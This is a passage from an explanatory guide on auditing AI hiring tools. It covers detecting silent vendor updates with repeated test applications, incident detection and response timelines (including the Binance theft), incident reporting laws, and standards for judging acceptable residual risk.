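The ICO (2024) reported that the companies accepted or partially accepted every recommendation, and it published questions for employers to ask before buying a tool. A company may accept a recommendation without carrying it out, and partial acceptance could leave out a large part of it. The regulator's later study of employers and its 2026 consultation looked at how employers use the tools, so neither shows whether the vendors fixed the problems the audits had found. The employer's auditor can ask the vendor whether it took part in the audits and, if so, request evidence of the changes it made.

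### Tests that need no help from the vendor

The employer can detect many changes in the tool by sending it the same applications repeatedly. Suppose the auditor assembles 500 past applications, with identifying details changed. The tool recommended rejecting 300 of them and passed 200, the same proportions as in the full year. Experienced recruiters judge every application independently and find that 15 of the 300 recommended rejections are wrong.

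The auditor runs the whole set several times before relying on it. If the tool always gives the same recommendations, any later difference indicates a change. If its recommendations sometimes conflict, as the MyCity chatbot's answers did, the auditor has to measure this normal variation first. The test applications must go through the live account with the live settings, and carry the hidden marker used for seeded errors so that they don't enter the hiring statistics. The employer keeps the set secret from the vendor, which could otherwise tune the tool to it.

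Running all 500 applications every day would cost too much if the vendor charges for each one. Running a different 50 each working day would cover the full set every two weeks and add 12,500 applications a year, a quarter of the real volume. The employer would run the rest only if a recommendation changed.

Version logging complements this test. For each recommendation, the employer's software records the time, the score, the cut-off, any prompt, and the tool and model versions that the vendor reports. The reported versions don't prove which model was used, because a product may refer to a model by a general name that the developer can later attach to a newer one. The employer can still use the log to identify which applicants a known change affected.

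**A silent update.** Suppose the vendor replaces the underlying model one Tuesday night without telling anyone. The version label and the daily number of recommended rejections stay the same. On Wednesday morning, 3 of the 50 test recommendations differ from earlier runs. The employer runs the full set and finds 30 differences:

| Change | Applications | Of these, qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Passed before, rejected now | 15 | 12 |
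| Rejected before, passed now | 15 | 3 |

There are still 300 rejections, but 24 are now wrong instead of 15, or 8% instead of 5%. Over a year, that would mean about 2,400 wrong recommendations instead of 1,500. The update harmed twelve qualified applicants and helped three. If it were equally likely to harm or help a qualified applicant, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time.

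Using the same applications twice makes the comparison much more sensitive. If the auditor had instead drawn a new random sample of 300 rejections after the update, a gap as large as the one between 15 and 24 errors would arise by chance alone about one time in seven.

The sooner the employer notices a change, the fewer people it has to recheck. If 6% of recommendations change, a daily run of 50 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Here the employer has to recheck only Wednesday's recommended rejections, about 120. With a weekly run, it would have had to recheck up to 600. It could also hold rejection emails until the next clean run, though applicants would wait longer.

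The test set can miss small changes. An update that altered one recommendation in 1,000 would affect about 50 applicants a year but would have a 61% chance of changing nothing in the set of 500. The set also goes out of date as the employer advertises new types of job, so the auditor should replace part of it regularly and keep the rest for comparison.

**A switch-off trial.** After finding a harmful update, the employer may want to return to the old version, but a vendor that hosts the tool may no longer offer it. The employer then needs to know whether it can work without the tool. About 200 applications arrive each working day, and its recruiters have four hours a day between them, enough for 24 careful ten-minute screenings. The queue would grow by 176 applications a day and reach 880 after five working days. A contingency plan that relies on recruiters screening manually would therefore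 fail a test of its design, even before a trial in which the tool is switched off.

The employer could keep using the tool to pass applicants and hold only those it recommends rejecting, which would leave fewer people waiting. It could also extend closing dates or bring in temporary staff. The auditor should test the chosen plan on a quiet day, with all incoming applications saved. If the vendor's bill for that day includes applications beyond those the plan allows, some of the employer's software was still sending data to the tool.

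## Testing monitoring and incident response

A plan for working without the tool helps only if someone notices when the tool should be switched off. Monitoring is the routine checking that should reveal this, and incident response is everything the organisation does afterwards. Both matter most between audits because, as Brundage and colleagues warn, an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Auditors test both largely by measuring how long the organisation takes to detect a fault and respond to it, because a fault that lasts longer usually affects more people.

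### What counts as an AI incident

For audit purposes, an AI incident is an event or pattern of events in which a deployment harmed people, breached an obligation or came close to doing either. It counts even if no alarm went off and nobody complained.

The organisation also needs a threshold for what counts as an incident. The invented employer's tool makes about 1,500 wrong recommendations in an ordinary year, and nobody would read the log if each one were an incident. But if none were, an update that doubled the number wouldn't count either. The employer could open an incident whenever more than 7% of recommended rejections turn out to be wrong, or whenever a single cause affects ten or more applicants. Recruiters would still correct the other errors they find.

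Thresholds matter most for slow harms, which may never trigger an alarm. Drift is a gradual change in a system's performance, for example because different people start applying. Suppose the share of wrong recommendations rises by a quarter of a percentage point each month, from 5% to 8% over a year. Each month looks much like the one before, but the year includes about 490 additional wrong recommendations. The employer would have to compare each month with a fixed baseline to see the rise. Rerunning the same test applications wouldn't reveal it if the applicants had changed and the tool hadn't, so someone also has to re-screen a sample of recent applications.

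Errors can also become less evenly split between groups while the total stays the same. If wrong recommendations fell from 5% to 3% of group A's recommended rejections and rose from 5% to 9% of group B's, the tool would still make about 1,500 errors a year, so an alarm based on the overall error rate wouldn't go off.

### Following one incident

Suppose the vendor updates the employer's tool on day 1. Complaints rise on day 20, and the employer switches the tool off on day 34. The auditor reconstructs the incident in six stages.

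| Stage | Evidence | Measure | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Alerts, test results, dated complaints | Time from the start of the fault until someone notices it | Several teams each receive a few complaints, and nobody adds them up |
| Triage: deciding how serious it is and who handles it | The incident ticket, with its times, severity rating and owner | Time from the first report to a named owner | Staff treat each complaint as one person's grievance |
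| Containment | Settings, decision logs, outgoing mail | Time from detection to the last harmful decision | The tool is off, but rejections already in the queue still go out |
| Notice | Letters to applicants, receipts from authorities | Share of affected people told, and how soon | The employer tells the vendor and its lawyers, but not the applicants |
| Repair | Rechecked applications and changed outcomes | Share of wrong rejections corrected while the job is still open | The vendor fixes the tool, but nobody revisits its past recommendations |
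| Learning | A changed rule, setting or test | Whether staff would catch the same fault sooner | The review recommends more training, and nobody follows it up |

The time to detect is 19 days if someone noticed the complaints as soon as they rose. The auditor should take the starting date from the vendor's release records, because an employer that counts from the first complaint can report that it detected the fault immediately.

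Containment took another 14 days. If the ticket shows that nobody was responsible for the problem until day 27, the employer lost half of that time in triage and the other half waiting for a decision, and better alerts wouldn't have shortened either part.

The number of people affected depends on what the employer counts. At 30,000 recommended rejections a year, there would be about 2,800 in 34 days (30,000 × 34 ÷ 365). Suppose the update raised the share of wrong recommendations from 5% to 8%. About 224 of the 2,800 would then be wrong, 84 more than usual. If recruiters still caught 55% of the errors, they would have wrongly rejected about 100 people, roughly 38 more than without the update. An incident report that includes only one of these figures should specify which one it is.

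The employer doesn't yet know who those people are. Rechecking all 2,800 applications at ten minutes each would take about 467 hours, nearly half the time its recruiters have for reviews in a year. If the vendor can still run the old version, the employer can send the same applications through it and start with those the old version would have passed. If these make up 5% of the total, rechecking all 140 would take about 23 hours. This finds the people harmed by the update, but not those whom both versions wrongly recommended rejecting. The employer could write to everyone else and offer a second review.

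### What a weekly test would have saved

A weekly run of the employer's test applications would have revealed the update by day 7, assuming it changed enough recommendations to show up. How much harm that prevents depends on how fast the employer acts.

| What happens | Tool switched off | Recommended rejections by then | Additional wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints reveal the fault, and the employer takes 14 days to act | Day 34 | 2,800 | 84 |
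| The weekly test reveals it, and the employer takes 14 days to act | Day 21 | 1,730 | 52 |
| Complaints reveal it, and the employer acts the next day | Day 21 | 1,730 | 52 |
| The weekly test reveals it, and the employer acts the same day | Day 7 | 580 | 17 |

Using the test set and switching the tool off immediately would have spared about 2,220 people from a recommendation by the faulty version. With the same two-week delay, the test set would have spared only about 1,070. The employer could have achieved the same reduction without a test set by giving someone the authority to switch the tool off on day 21. Testing 50 applications a week still takes little work, at 2,600 a year, and is especially useful for faults that applicants can't see and so never complain about.

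### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion in digital assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blames North Korean hackers, and North Korea denies it. The attackers misused one of Binance's internal AI tools to get further into its systems. *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Binance's investigation doesn't establish that an AI model planned or carried out the theft on its own. The case is useful to auditors mainly because the timing of so much of the response is known.

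Binance's security team caught an early part of the attack in June, when it detected an infection on an engineer's computer, replaced the machine and reset his credentials. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attackers had already learned what he worked on and who his colleagues were. They later got into another engineer's computer, and on 20 October they used it and the AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems, nine days before the theft began.

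Binance's June response would have scored well on time to detect and time to contain. An auditor would also have asked what the attackers could have learned before Binance replaced the computer, and whether anyone was watching the colleagues' accounts more closely as a result. A cybersecurity expert interviewed for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* saw the company's AI tools as part of its exposure. Internal AI tools therefore belong in the inventory and the incident plan, even if no customer uses them.

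In its initial findings, Binance (2026) also reported that it had detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korea-linked threats during the year. The figure shows that its security team was active, but not what share of the threats the team caught.

The main events on 29 October, with Chowdhary's New York times converted to UTC, were as follows:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the first transfer |
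|---|---|---|
| 20:05 | Unauthorised transfers begin | – |
| 20:38 | Taylor Monahan, an outside security researcher, contacts Tether, which issues a digital currency tied to the dollar | 33 minutes |
| 21:15 | Binance publicly acknowledges a potential security issue | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 23:56 | The last unauthorised transfer completes | 3 hours 51 minutes |
| 00:10 | Binance revokes the attackers' remaining permission | 4 hours 5 minutes |

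Binance received an internal alert after the first large transfers, but its account of the evening doesn't give the time of the alert, so outsiders can't calculate the most basic measure, the time to detect. The Straits Times' *Gone in 20 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded* (2026) reports that the hackers drained the wallets in about 20 minutes. If most of the money left that quickly, a response that depended on people reading an alert and agreeing what to do was probably too slow, and only an automatic limit on transfers could have prevented most of the loss.

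Much of the containment happened outside Binance. Tether and Circle, which both issue dollar-linked currencies, began freezing transactions less than 30 minutes after Monahan's warning. By about 21:25 they had announced freezes of more than $2.3 billion. Binance later put the total frozen or intercepted at about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the affected assets. A response plan should therefore list the outside organisations that can stop the harm, and someone should check that the contact details work.

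Binance also suspended withdrawals, but this didn't stop all the losses because the attackers had obtained permissions that worked outside the normal withdrawal system. Binance had to develop a special procedure to revoke them. An auditor who tested only whether staff could suspend withdrawals would have passed a control that couldn't fully contain this theft.

Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published on 30 October, suggested that the cause of the attack might be one engineer's compromised laptop. Four days later, the company described a campaign that had lasted months. Repairing only that laptop would have left other problems in place, though the first explanation wasn't necessarily careless. According to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026), Binance rebuilt the AI tool along with the affected wallet systems.

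Binance had restored withdrawals by 26 November, four weeks after the theft, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Reopens Cryptocurrency Withdrawals After October Security Incident* (2026). *Binance taps Google's Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that the company has hired three outside firms to review its security procedures. The detailed account of the response still comes largely from Binance, which calls it initial.

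### Testing the response before an incident

Most deployers have no such timeline to study, so the auditor has to create one.

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle an incident talk through a fictional one while a facilitator releases the facts a few at a time. At the invented employer, the incident might begin at 4:45 on a Friday afternoon with three similar complaints, while the head of recruitment is on leave. The facilitator asks who can switch off the tool and how to reach that person. The exercise takes only one meeting and would reveal within minutes that nobody has clear authority to suspend the tool. But participants tend to assume that the software will do what they expect, so the auditor needs other tests for the technical side.

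An auditor can test whether monitoring works by injecting a fault. For example, the auditor feeds the monitoring software a false daily count of 140 recommended rejections instead of 120, without changing any real applicant's recommendation, and tells only the person responsible for safety during the test. The auditor then records when the software sends the alert, when someone opens it and when someone acts on it. If the alert arrives in two minutes but stays unread in a shared mailbox for six days, the control has failed even though the software worked.

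For a replay, the auditor runs the dated records of a past incident through the current monitoring rules. Suppose that after the 34-day incident the employer adds an alert for 15 or more requests for a second review in one week. It normally gets about eight a week, so the alert would go off by chance only about once every 13 months, which is a tolerable rate of false alarms. But if the replay shows 9 requests in the first week, 11 in the second and 16 in the third, the alert wouldn't have gone off until about day 21, when staff had already noticed the complaints. The alert would hardly have helped, and the employer still needs the weekly test. Replaying another organisation's incident is also useful, because staff may have designed the new rules around their own.

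A timed rollback measures how long containment takes. The clock starts when an authorised person orders a return to the previous version, or a switch to the manual plan if the vendor no longer offers that version. It stops when the faulty version can no longer affect anyone. Suppose staff switch off the tool in ten minutes, but the mail system has already queued 80 rejections for that night. Unless someone also stops the queue, the rejections will still go out, and the employer will have the same type of problem as Binance, on a much smaller scale. After the rollback, the auditor runs the test applications again to confirm that the old recommendations have returned.

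Complaint tracing is a way to find incidents that people reported but the organisation never recognised. The auditor reads a random sample of complaints, including those that staff closed as routine, and checks each against the definition of an incident. Grouping the complaints by date, job type and tool version is important because it can reveal patterns that a single complaint would not, such as nine complaints in a fortnight about unexplained rejections for the same type of job. Recruiters' reversals, helpdesk tickets and vendors' notices can reveal other missed incidents.

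### Why an empty incident log is weak evidence

If the employer reports no AI incidents last year, the auditor can't tell why from the incident log alone. The employer may have been careful or lucky. It may also have a definition of an incident that excludes slow harms, monitoring that doesn't work or staff who are afraid to report problems.

Even perfect records would leave a lot of uncertainty about the incident rate. If incidents occur independently at an average rate of three a year, about one year in twenty will have none, so one year without incidents can't rule out a rate just below that. Poor records make the evidence much weaker. If the employer had four incidents and each had a 30% chance of being logged, the chance of an empty log would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%.

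When the log does contain incidents, the auditor can estimate how many are missing by comparing it with another source. Suppose the log has ten incidents, complaint tracing finds eight, and four appear in both. The log contains half of the incidents found through complaints, which suggests that it captured about half of all incidents and that the total is about 20 (10 × 8 ÷ 4). The two sources contain 14 different incidents between them, so about six may be missing from both. The estimate assumes that appearing in one source doesn't make an incident more likely to appear in the other. Serious incidents are probably more likely to appear in both, so the true total may be higher.

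An organisation that records more incidents than it did last year may have become better at finding them. A manager whose bonus depends on a low count has a reason not to look for incidents. An auditor can have more confidence in an empty log if staff caught the injected faults and tracing complaints revealed no incidents that should have been logged.

### Reporting duties

Three laws often mentioned in discussions of AI incidents apply to different companies, and none currently requires the hypothetical employer to report a faulty hiring tool.

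| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Up to 15 days after becoming aware of a serious incident; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No effect on hiring tools until 2 December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
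| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours after determining that a critical safety incident has occurred | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 applies the 15-day duty to any frontier developer, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) limits it to large ones. The statute uses the broader term, "frontier developer." Both state laws set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ computing operations in training, far beyond what an ordinary deployer would use.

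SB 53 also covers only extreme events, so thousands of wrong rejections wouldn't qualify. Critical safety incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Assembly's analysis describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to CalMatters (2025), the incident reports are closed to public records requests, so deployers can't learn much from them. California's Office of Emergency Services will start publishing a report on the incidents in 2027.

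The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* contrasts New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident with California's 15-day deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), written before the final amendments, describes New York's period as starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred and California's as starting when the developer discovers one. On that reading, New York's deadline can fall after California's, and a developer that spent three weeks deciding whether an event qualified could still meet New York's. An auditor should therefore also measure the time from the first warning to that decision. The developer's report to New York must explain why the event qualifies, and the state's attorney general enforces the law, according to IRMI.

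Article 73 is the most relevant of the three to the invented employer. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the duties in the EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Discrimination in hiring could fall into the last category, so an update that mainly harmed group B might be reportable even though nobody was physically hurt.

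The employer would have to inform the vendor immediately, and the vendor, as provider, would have to file the report. The deadlines in the table are outer limits, since the provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have caused it. If the employer had recognised a serious incident on day 20 and told the vendor that day, the 15 days would have run out on day 35. A team that considered reporting only after the tool was off would have had one day left.

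## Judging whether the remaining risk may be accepted

Even in a year without incidents, the invented employer turns away some qualified people because the tool makes a mistake and a recruiter misses it. No realistic set of controls would prevent every such rejection, so management and the board have to decide how many the organisation may accept. The auditor uses the results of control tests to estimate the remaining risk, and checks whether the people who accepted it had the authority and the facts to do so.

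### From an assumed catch rate to a measured one

According to the IIA's guide to the current standards for internal auditors (2024), auditors judge the significance of a finding by evaluating the design of the existing controls, then their effectiveness, and only then the residual risk. The effectiveness step is easy to skip because anyone can enter a plausible percentage in a spreadsheet. Suppose the employer's risk manager wrote in the risk file that recruiters catch 90% of the tool's wrong recommendations, although nobody had measured it, and the recruiters caught 55% in the seeded-error test.

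| Share of 1,500 wrong recommendations caught | Where the figure comes from | Wrong rejections left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | The risk manager's assumption | 150 |
| 69% | Upper end of the test's 95% interval | 465 |
| 55% | The test result | 675 |
| 40% | Lower end of the interval | 900 |

The best estimate is four and a half times the risk file's figure of 150, and even the most favourable end of the interval is three times as high, so the auditor can firmly reject the file's figure.

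The auditor can be less sure whether the employer exceeds its own limit of 600 wrong rejections a year. Recruiters would have to catch 60% of the 1,500 wrong recommendations to stay within it. Even if they did, they would catch 22 or fewer of 40 planted errors about three times in ten. The 1,500 is also an estimate, and combining the two uncertainties widens the range for wrong rejections to roughly 380 to 1,120. To tell a 55% catch rate from a 60% one, the auditor would need about 380 planted errors, which would take most of a year at two a day. The money would be better spent on improving the review. In the meantime, the auditor can report that the best estimate is above the limit and that the employer hasn't shown that it complies.

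The auditor should also report the untested 90% figure as a separate finding. According to the IIA, internal auditors who can't obtain relevant evidence must decide whether to report its absence as a finding. A senior manager may have approved this deployment because of the 90% figure, without supporting evidence for it.

### Controls that fail together

An obvious response is to have a second recruiter check every rejection that the first one confirms. If each recruiter misses 45% of errors, it is tempting to multiply:

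1,500 × 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 304

The multiplication is valid only if the second recruiter is as likely to catch the errors the first one missed as any others. That is rarely true, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that recruiters catch 80% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones, and that the tool makes equally many of each. Of the 675 errors that get past the first recruiter, 525 are subtle. The second recruiter therefore catches only 41% of the 675, which leaves 398 wrong rejections instead of 304.

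That calculation still assumes that the two recruiters don't influence each other. But the second one may see the first one's sign-off, have the same two minutes, and paste the application into the same chatbot. If the second recruiter caught only one in five of the remaining errors, 540 would be left. An auditor can measure the combined effect of the reviews by sending planted errors through both and counting how many get past both. Testing each recruiter separately and multiplying the results would rely on the same assumption.

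Controls of different kinds can also share a cause of failure. If the employer's recruiters, its weekly test of the tool and its complaints log all depend on one overworked manager, all three controls may lapse in the same fortnight. The auditor can look for this by listing the people, software and data that each control needs, then checking which controls would be affected if any one of these were missing.

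### What a coloured matrix hides

Many organisations record residual risk in a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity with cells coloured green, amber or red. A matrix is a poor basis for accepting any individual risk, though it is a quick way to sort many risks in a meeting.

Suppose an amber cell covers moderate harm to between 100 and 1,000 people a year. The assumed 150 wrong rejections, the measured 675 and the pessimistic 900 all fall in that range, so the board sees the same rating after the catch rate is corrected. A second review that spared 277 people would also leave the rating amber, and might look like a waste of money. If the employer lists the risk separately for ten departments, each department has about 68 wrong rejections and is rated green.

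Likelihood is just as easy to adjust. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that a probability depends on which event is counted. The 675 wrong rejections are 1.35% of all applications, which a manager might call unlikely, but 5% of the 13,500 qualified applicants. On an average working day, the chance that the employer wrongly rejects at least one person is about 93%. All three figures are correct. The paper calls it "risk hacking" when an organisation that assesses itself picks the interpretation that suits it, and recommends requiring estimates under several interpretations.

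Multiplying likelihood by severity can also make a rare disaster look minor. If there is a one-in-200 chance each year that a breach exposes the medical details of all 50,000 applicants, the expected number of victims is 250 a year. That is well below 675, yet many people would worry about the breach more. Gasiola and colleagues argue for looking at severity first and estimating probability afterwards, which they think fits the structure of the AI Act better than simply multiplying the two. The drawback is that somebody can imagine a terrible outcome for almost any system, but this approach at least forces people to discuss the breach before they dismiss it as unlikely.

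### Appetite, obligation and acceptance

When a manager tells an auditor that a risk is "acceptable", the word may refer to any of three different judgements.

| Question | What settles it | Answer at the invented employer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the risk within the organisation's appetite and tolerance? | Limits set by the board | Probably not: the best estimate is 675 and the limit is 600 |
| Does the organisation meet its obligations to others? | The law, contract or promise behind each entry in the obligations register | Not for everyone: 30 of the 400 people who asked for a second review have no recorded reply |
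| Did an authorised person accept the risk on true information? | The acceptance record and the evidence behind it | No: the HR director signed for 150 wrong rejections |

The board could bring the 675 within its risk appetite by raising the limit to 1,000, but this would improve nothing for any applicant. An organisation sets its appetite to serve its own aims. The people it wrongly rejects don't share those aims and had no vote on the limit, so the limit doesn't release the board from what it owes them. Similarly, if the board tolerated late replies to 10% of second-review requests, 30 missing replies out of 400 would be within tolerance. If those 30 people heard nothing, the employer still broke its promise to each of them.

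The opposite can happen too. A deployment may be lawful and still expose the organisation to more bad publicity than its board wants.

The HR director may have had full authority to accept 150 wrong rejections, and may have signed in good faith, but nobody has yet accepted the other 525. The auditor should report the acceptance as invalid for the risk that actually exists, and separately consider whether the director should have asked where the 90% came from.

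### Rival standards for how much reduction is enough

Obligations to reduce a risk often set no numerical threshold. A law may not specify how far an organisation must reduce the risk, and lawyers and engineers have several competing answers.

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. This standard is attractive because a company can't justify a weak control by citing its cost or by deciding for itself what other people's rights are worth. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, oppose the standard but grant that it might discourage companies from choosing the cheaper option whenever they are in doubt. They mainly object that a company can always add another measure, so it can't tell when it has done enough.

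They support this with the history of medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international risk management standard that allowed cost-benefit considerations. The revised European version required manufacturers to reduce all risks as far as possible, without taking economic considerations into account. The bodies that certify devices reported uncertainty about when manufacturers could stop reducing risk, and some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. The rule was intended to keep cost out of the decision, but it apparently encouraged some companies just to leave cost out of the risk file. If a risk file never mentions cost, it is therefore reasonable for an auditor to ask whether a separate economic analysis exists.

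In practice, companies under such a rule tend to stop reducing risk once they reach the "state of the art". That can amount to whatever the industry currently does, and the industry's practices may change for its own reasons. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google's announcement in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it would accept, to avoid losing ground to OpenAI.

The "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) standard requires organisations to keep reducing risk, but only up to a point. An organisation may refuse a safety measure only if the burden of adopting it is grossly disproportionate to the risk, a test English courts explained in a 1949 case against the National Coal Board. The test therefore favours safety from the start. Some risk managers require a greater disproportion as the potential harm grows, which suits systems with a small chance of a very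 serious failure. The standard's weakness is that a company and the people it might harm will rarely agree on where gross disproportion begins.

An economist would object to weighting the decision towards safety. Under a plain cost-benefit standard, an organisation adds precautions only as long as the next one prevents more harm than it costs. On this view, money spent beyond that point would do more good elsewhere, and heavy costs may keep useful systems from being built. This argument is serious when the system itself protects people, as a medical triage tool might, but weaker when those who save the money and those who suffer the harm are different people.

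It also requires a monetary value for each harm. Courts sometimes set one. Gasiola and colleagues mention a case in which an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to someone whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred. But they also note that the Commission, in its assessment of the AI Act, concluded that it couldn't put a monetary value on the effects on fundamental rights.

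Duty-of-care analysis comes from the law of negligence, where courts consider how likely the harm was, how bad it would be, what precautions would have cost, and how far they would have reduced the usefulness of the activity. A speed limit of 5 km per hour, for example, would prevent accidents but make roads much less useful. The Duty of Care Risk Analysis Standard (DoCRA), used mainly in information security, turns this analysis into a method for risk managers. The method is close to cost-benefit analysis, but risk managers must count harm to everyone the risk could affect, including people outside the organisation. A safeguard should also not be more burdensome than the risk it addresses.

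In a hybrid approach, the organisation quantifies what it can, using several measures chosen in advance so that nobody can pick the most flattering one afterwards. It describes in words the harms it can't quantify, especially harms to fundamental rights. Its governing body then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and records its reasons for each trade-off. This is less predictable than applying a formula, and a fluent writer can justify almost any decision. But an auditor can check more than they could with only a total score, because they can compare the reasons with the evidence.

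### Article 9(5) and the people it binds

The final AI Act adopted none of these standards by name. Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 9* text requires a provider to take measures such that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The provider must also eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible". The European Parliament had proposed "reasonably judged to be acceptable", but the final text omits "reasonably".

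Legal scholars disagree about how far the EU AI Act requires providers to reduce risk. On one reading, lawmakers allowed cost-benefit analysis when they removed the phrase "as far as possible", particularly since supporting innovation is one of the Act's stated aims. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, instead connects Article 9(5) with ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), under which a provider would have to keep reducing risk until further reduction became grossly disproportionate. He also argues that the acceptable level of risk falls over time, because a bias that cannot be removed now may become easy to remove later.

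A related dispute is whether a very useful system may carry more risk than a less useful one. Ebers (2024) criticises the Act for lacking a risk-benefit analysis, while defenders of the cost-benefit reading answer that "acceptable" is broad enough to include one. Article 9 lacks the explicit reference to the balance of benefit and risk found in the EU's rules on medical devices, so Ebers's reading of the text is the more natural one, even if the result is less sensible.

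Courts haven't been able to settle this for hiring tools because the rules don't apply to them until December 2027. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the postponement gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards, and that providers who follow these will be presumed to comply. But a general standard is unlikely to state how many wrong rejections one employer may cause. Until there is better guidance, an auditor can test the risk against both the cost-benefit and the ALARP readings. The dispute doesn't matter for that deployment if both give the same answer, but the auditor should note any difference in the report.

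A more basic reason for the invented employer not to rely on Article 9 is that it binds providers. Schuett (2022) analysed the draft in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* and described the article as a backup for risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. Gasiola and colleagues write as if it also applied to deployers, but Article 9's closing paragraphs name only providers. Article 9 is also limited to risks that can reasonably be reduced through the design of the system or through technical information. The vendor could redesign the review screen and has to consider the training it can expect recruiters to have, but it can't give them ten minutes instead of two. Much of the employer's residual risk therefore falls outside the vendor's judgement of what is acceptable, so the employer can't adopt that judgement as its own.

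Deployers' duties under Article 26, described earlier, include competent oversight, monitoring, and suspending a system when they have reason to think it presents a risk. The European Commission text of that article contains no test of acceptable residual risk. It preserves deployers' other obligations under EU and national law, which for an employer include discrimination and data protection law. A deployer that asks only whether its remaining risk is "acceptable" under the AI Act is using a test that doesn't apply to it and may overlook its actual obligations.

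### How many reviews each standard would require

The standards are easier to compare on one decision. A second review of every confirmed rejection would cost the invented employer $40,000 a year, enough for about two more minutes on each of 29,175 applications. If the two reviews were independent, wrong rejections would fall from 675 to about 304, at a cost of $108 for each one avoided. With the mixture of obvious and subtle errors used above, the price is higher, and it rises with each further review:

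| Reviews of each recommended rejection | Wrong rejections left | Cost of the latest review per wrong rejection avoided |
|---|---|---|
| One | 675 | – |
| Two | 398 | $144 |
| Three | 263 | $298 |
| Four | 181 | $488 |
| Five | 126 | $728 |

Whether $144 is a lot depends on whose losses count. The employer itself loses little when it rejects a qualified person, because 20,000 other applicants have already advanced to the next stage. Suppose it loses $30 and counts only that loss. Then even the second review isn't worth the money, and the employer will stop after one.

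The applicant loses a chance of a job. Suppose one in 20 of the qualified people who reach the next stage is hired, and the job is worth $5,000 more to them than their next best option. The average loss is then $250, or $280 with the employer's share. Under cost-benefit analysis, the employer should pay for the second review but not the third. A duty-of-care analysis gives the same result, since a $40,000 burden would prevent about $78,000 of losses. Under ALARP, if "grossly disproportionate" means more than twice the harm avoided, the employer would have to pay up to $560 to prevent each loss, and so would need four reviews. Under "as far as possible", the employer would have no reason to stop at five.

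So the number of reviews required ranges from one to no limit, and the largest change in principle comes from including the applicants at all. Small changes in the figures can also change the result. If the job were worth $6,000 more instead of $5,000, the total loss would be $330 and plain cost-benefit analysis would require the third review as well. The employer has an interest in choosing the lower number, so an auditor should check that someone set these values before seeing the costs, and that people who might be harmed had a say. Fraser and Bello y Villarino similarly doubt that technical standards bodies, which consist largely of industry insiders, have the expertise or the legitimacy to decide how much risk to fundamental rights is acceptable.

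All these standards would require an employer to take the cheap measures first. For example, simplifying the form that recruiters fill in to reverse a rejection costs almost nothing. An employer that debated whether to pay for a fourth review but left the form unchanged would meet none of the standards.

### Why a good average can't offset an unequal outcome

Suppose the employer pays for the second review. In the earlier example, recruiters' corrections left an impact ratio of 0.75 because they had caught 70% of the errors affecting group A and only 25% of those affecting group B. If the second reviewers have the same blind spot, the result is:

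| Group | Share of applicants | Wrongly rejected after one review | Wrongly rejected after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 300 | 90 |
| B | 30% | 375 | 281 |
| Total | 100% | 675 | 371 |

The total falls by 45%, to well within the board's limit of 600, but the impact ratio rises only from 0.75 to 0.76. A member of group B was about three times as likely as a member of group A to be wrongly rejected before the second review, and about seven times as likely after it. Everyone's risk of wrongful rejection falls, which counts in favour of the second review but isn't an answer to a complaint of discrimination from one of the 281.

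The employer owes the duty not to discriminate to each applicant, so making 210 fewer mistakes in group A is no defence against a claim from someone in group B. Under the wording of Article 9(5), providers similarly have to judge the residual risk from each hazard acceptable, as well as the overall residual risk. A low overall risk therefore can't make up for a single hazard whose risk is unacceptable.

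If the gap remains within each type of job, the employer needs to justify or change the requirement or practice that causes it, although a ratio of 0.75 doesn't by itself prove that anyone broke the law. The likely remedy is to find out what recruiters overlook in group B's applications, perhaps qualifications from abroad or a career break, and teach every reviewer to recognise it. Giving only group B's applications an additional review might close the gap faster, but treating people differently because of their group may itself be unlawful.

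### When management accepts too much

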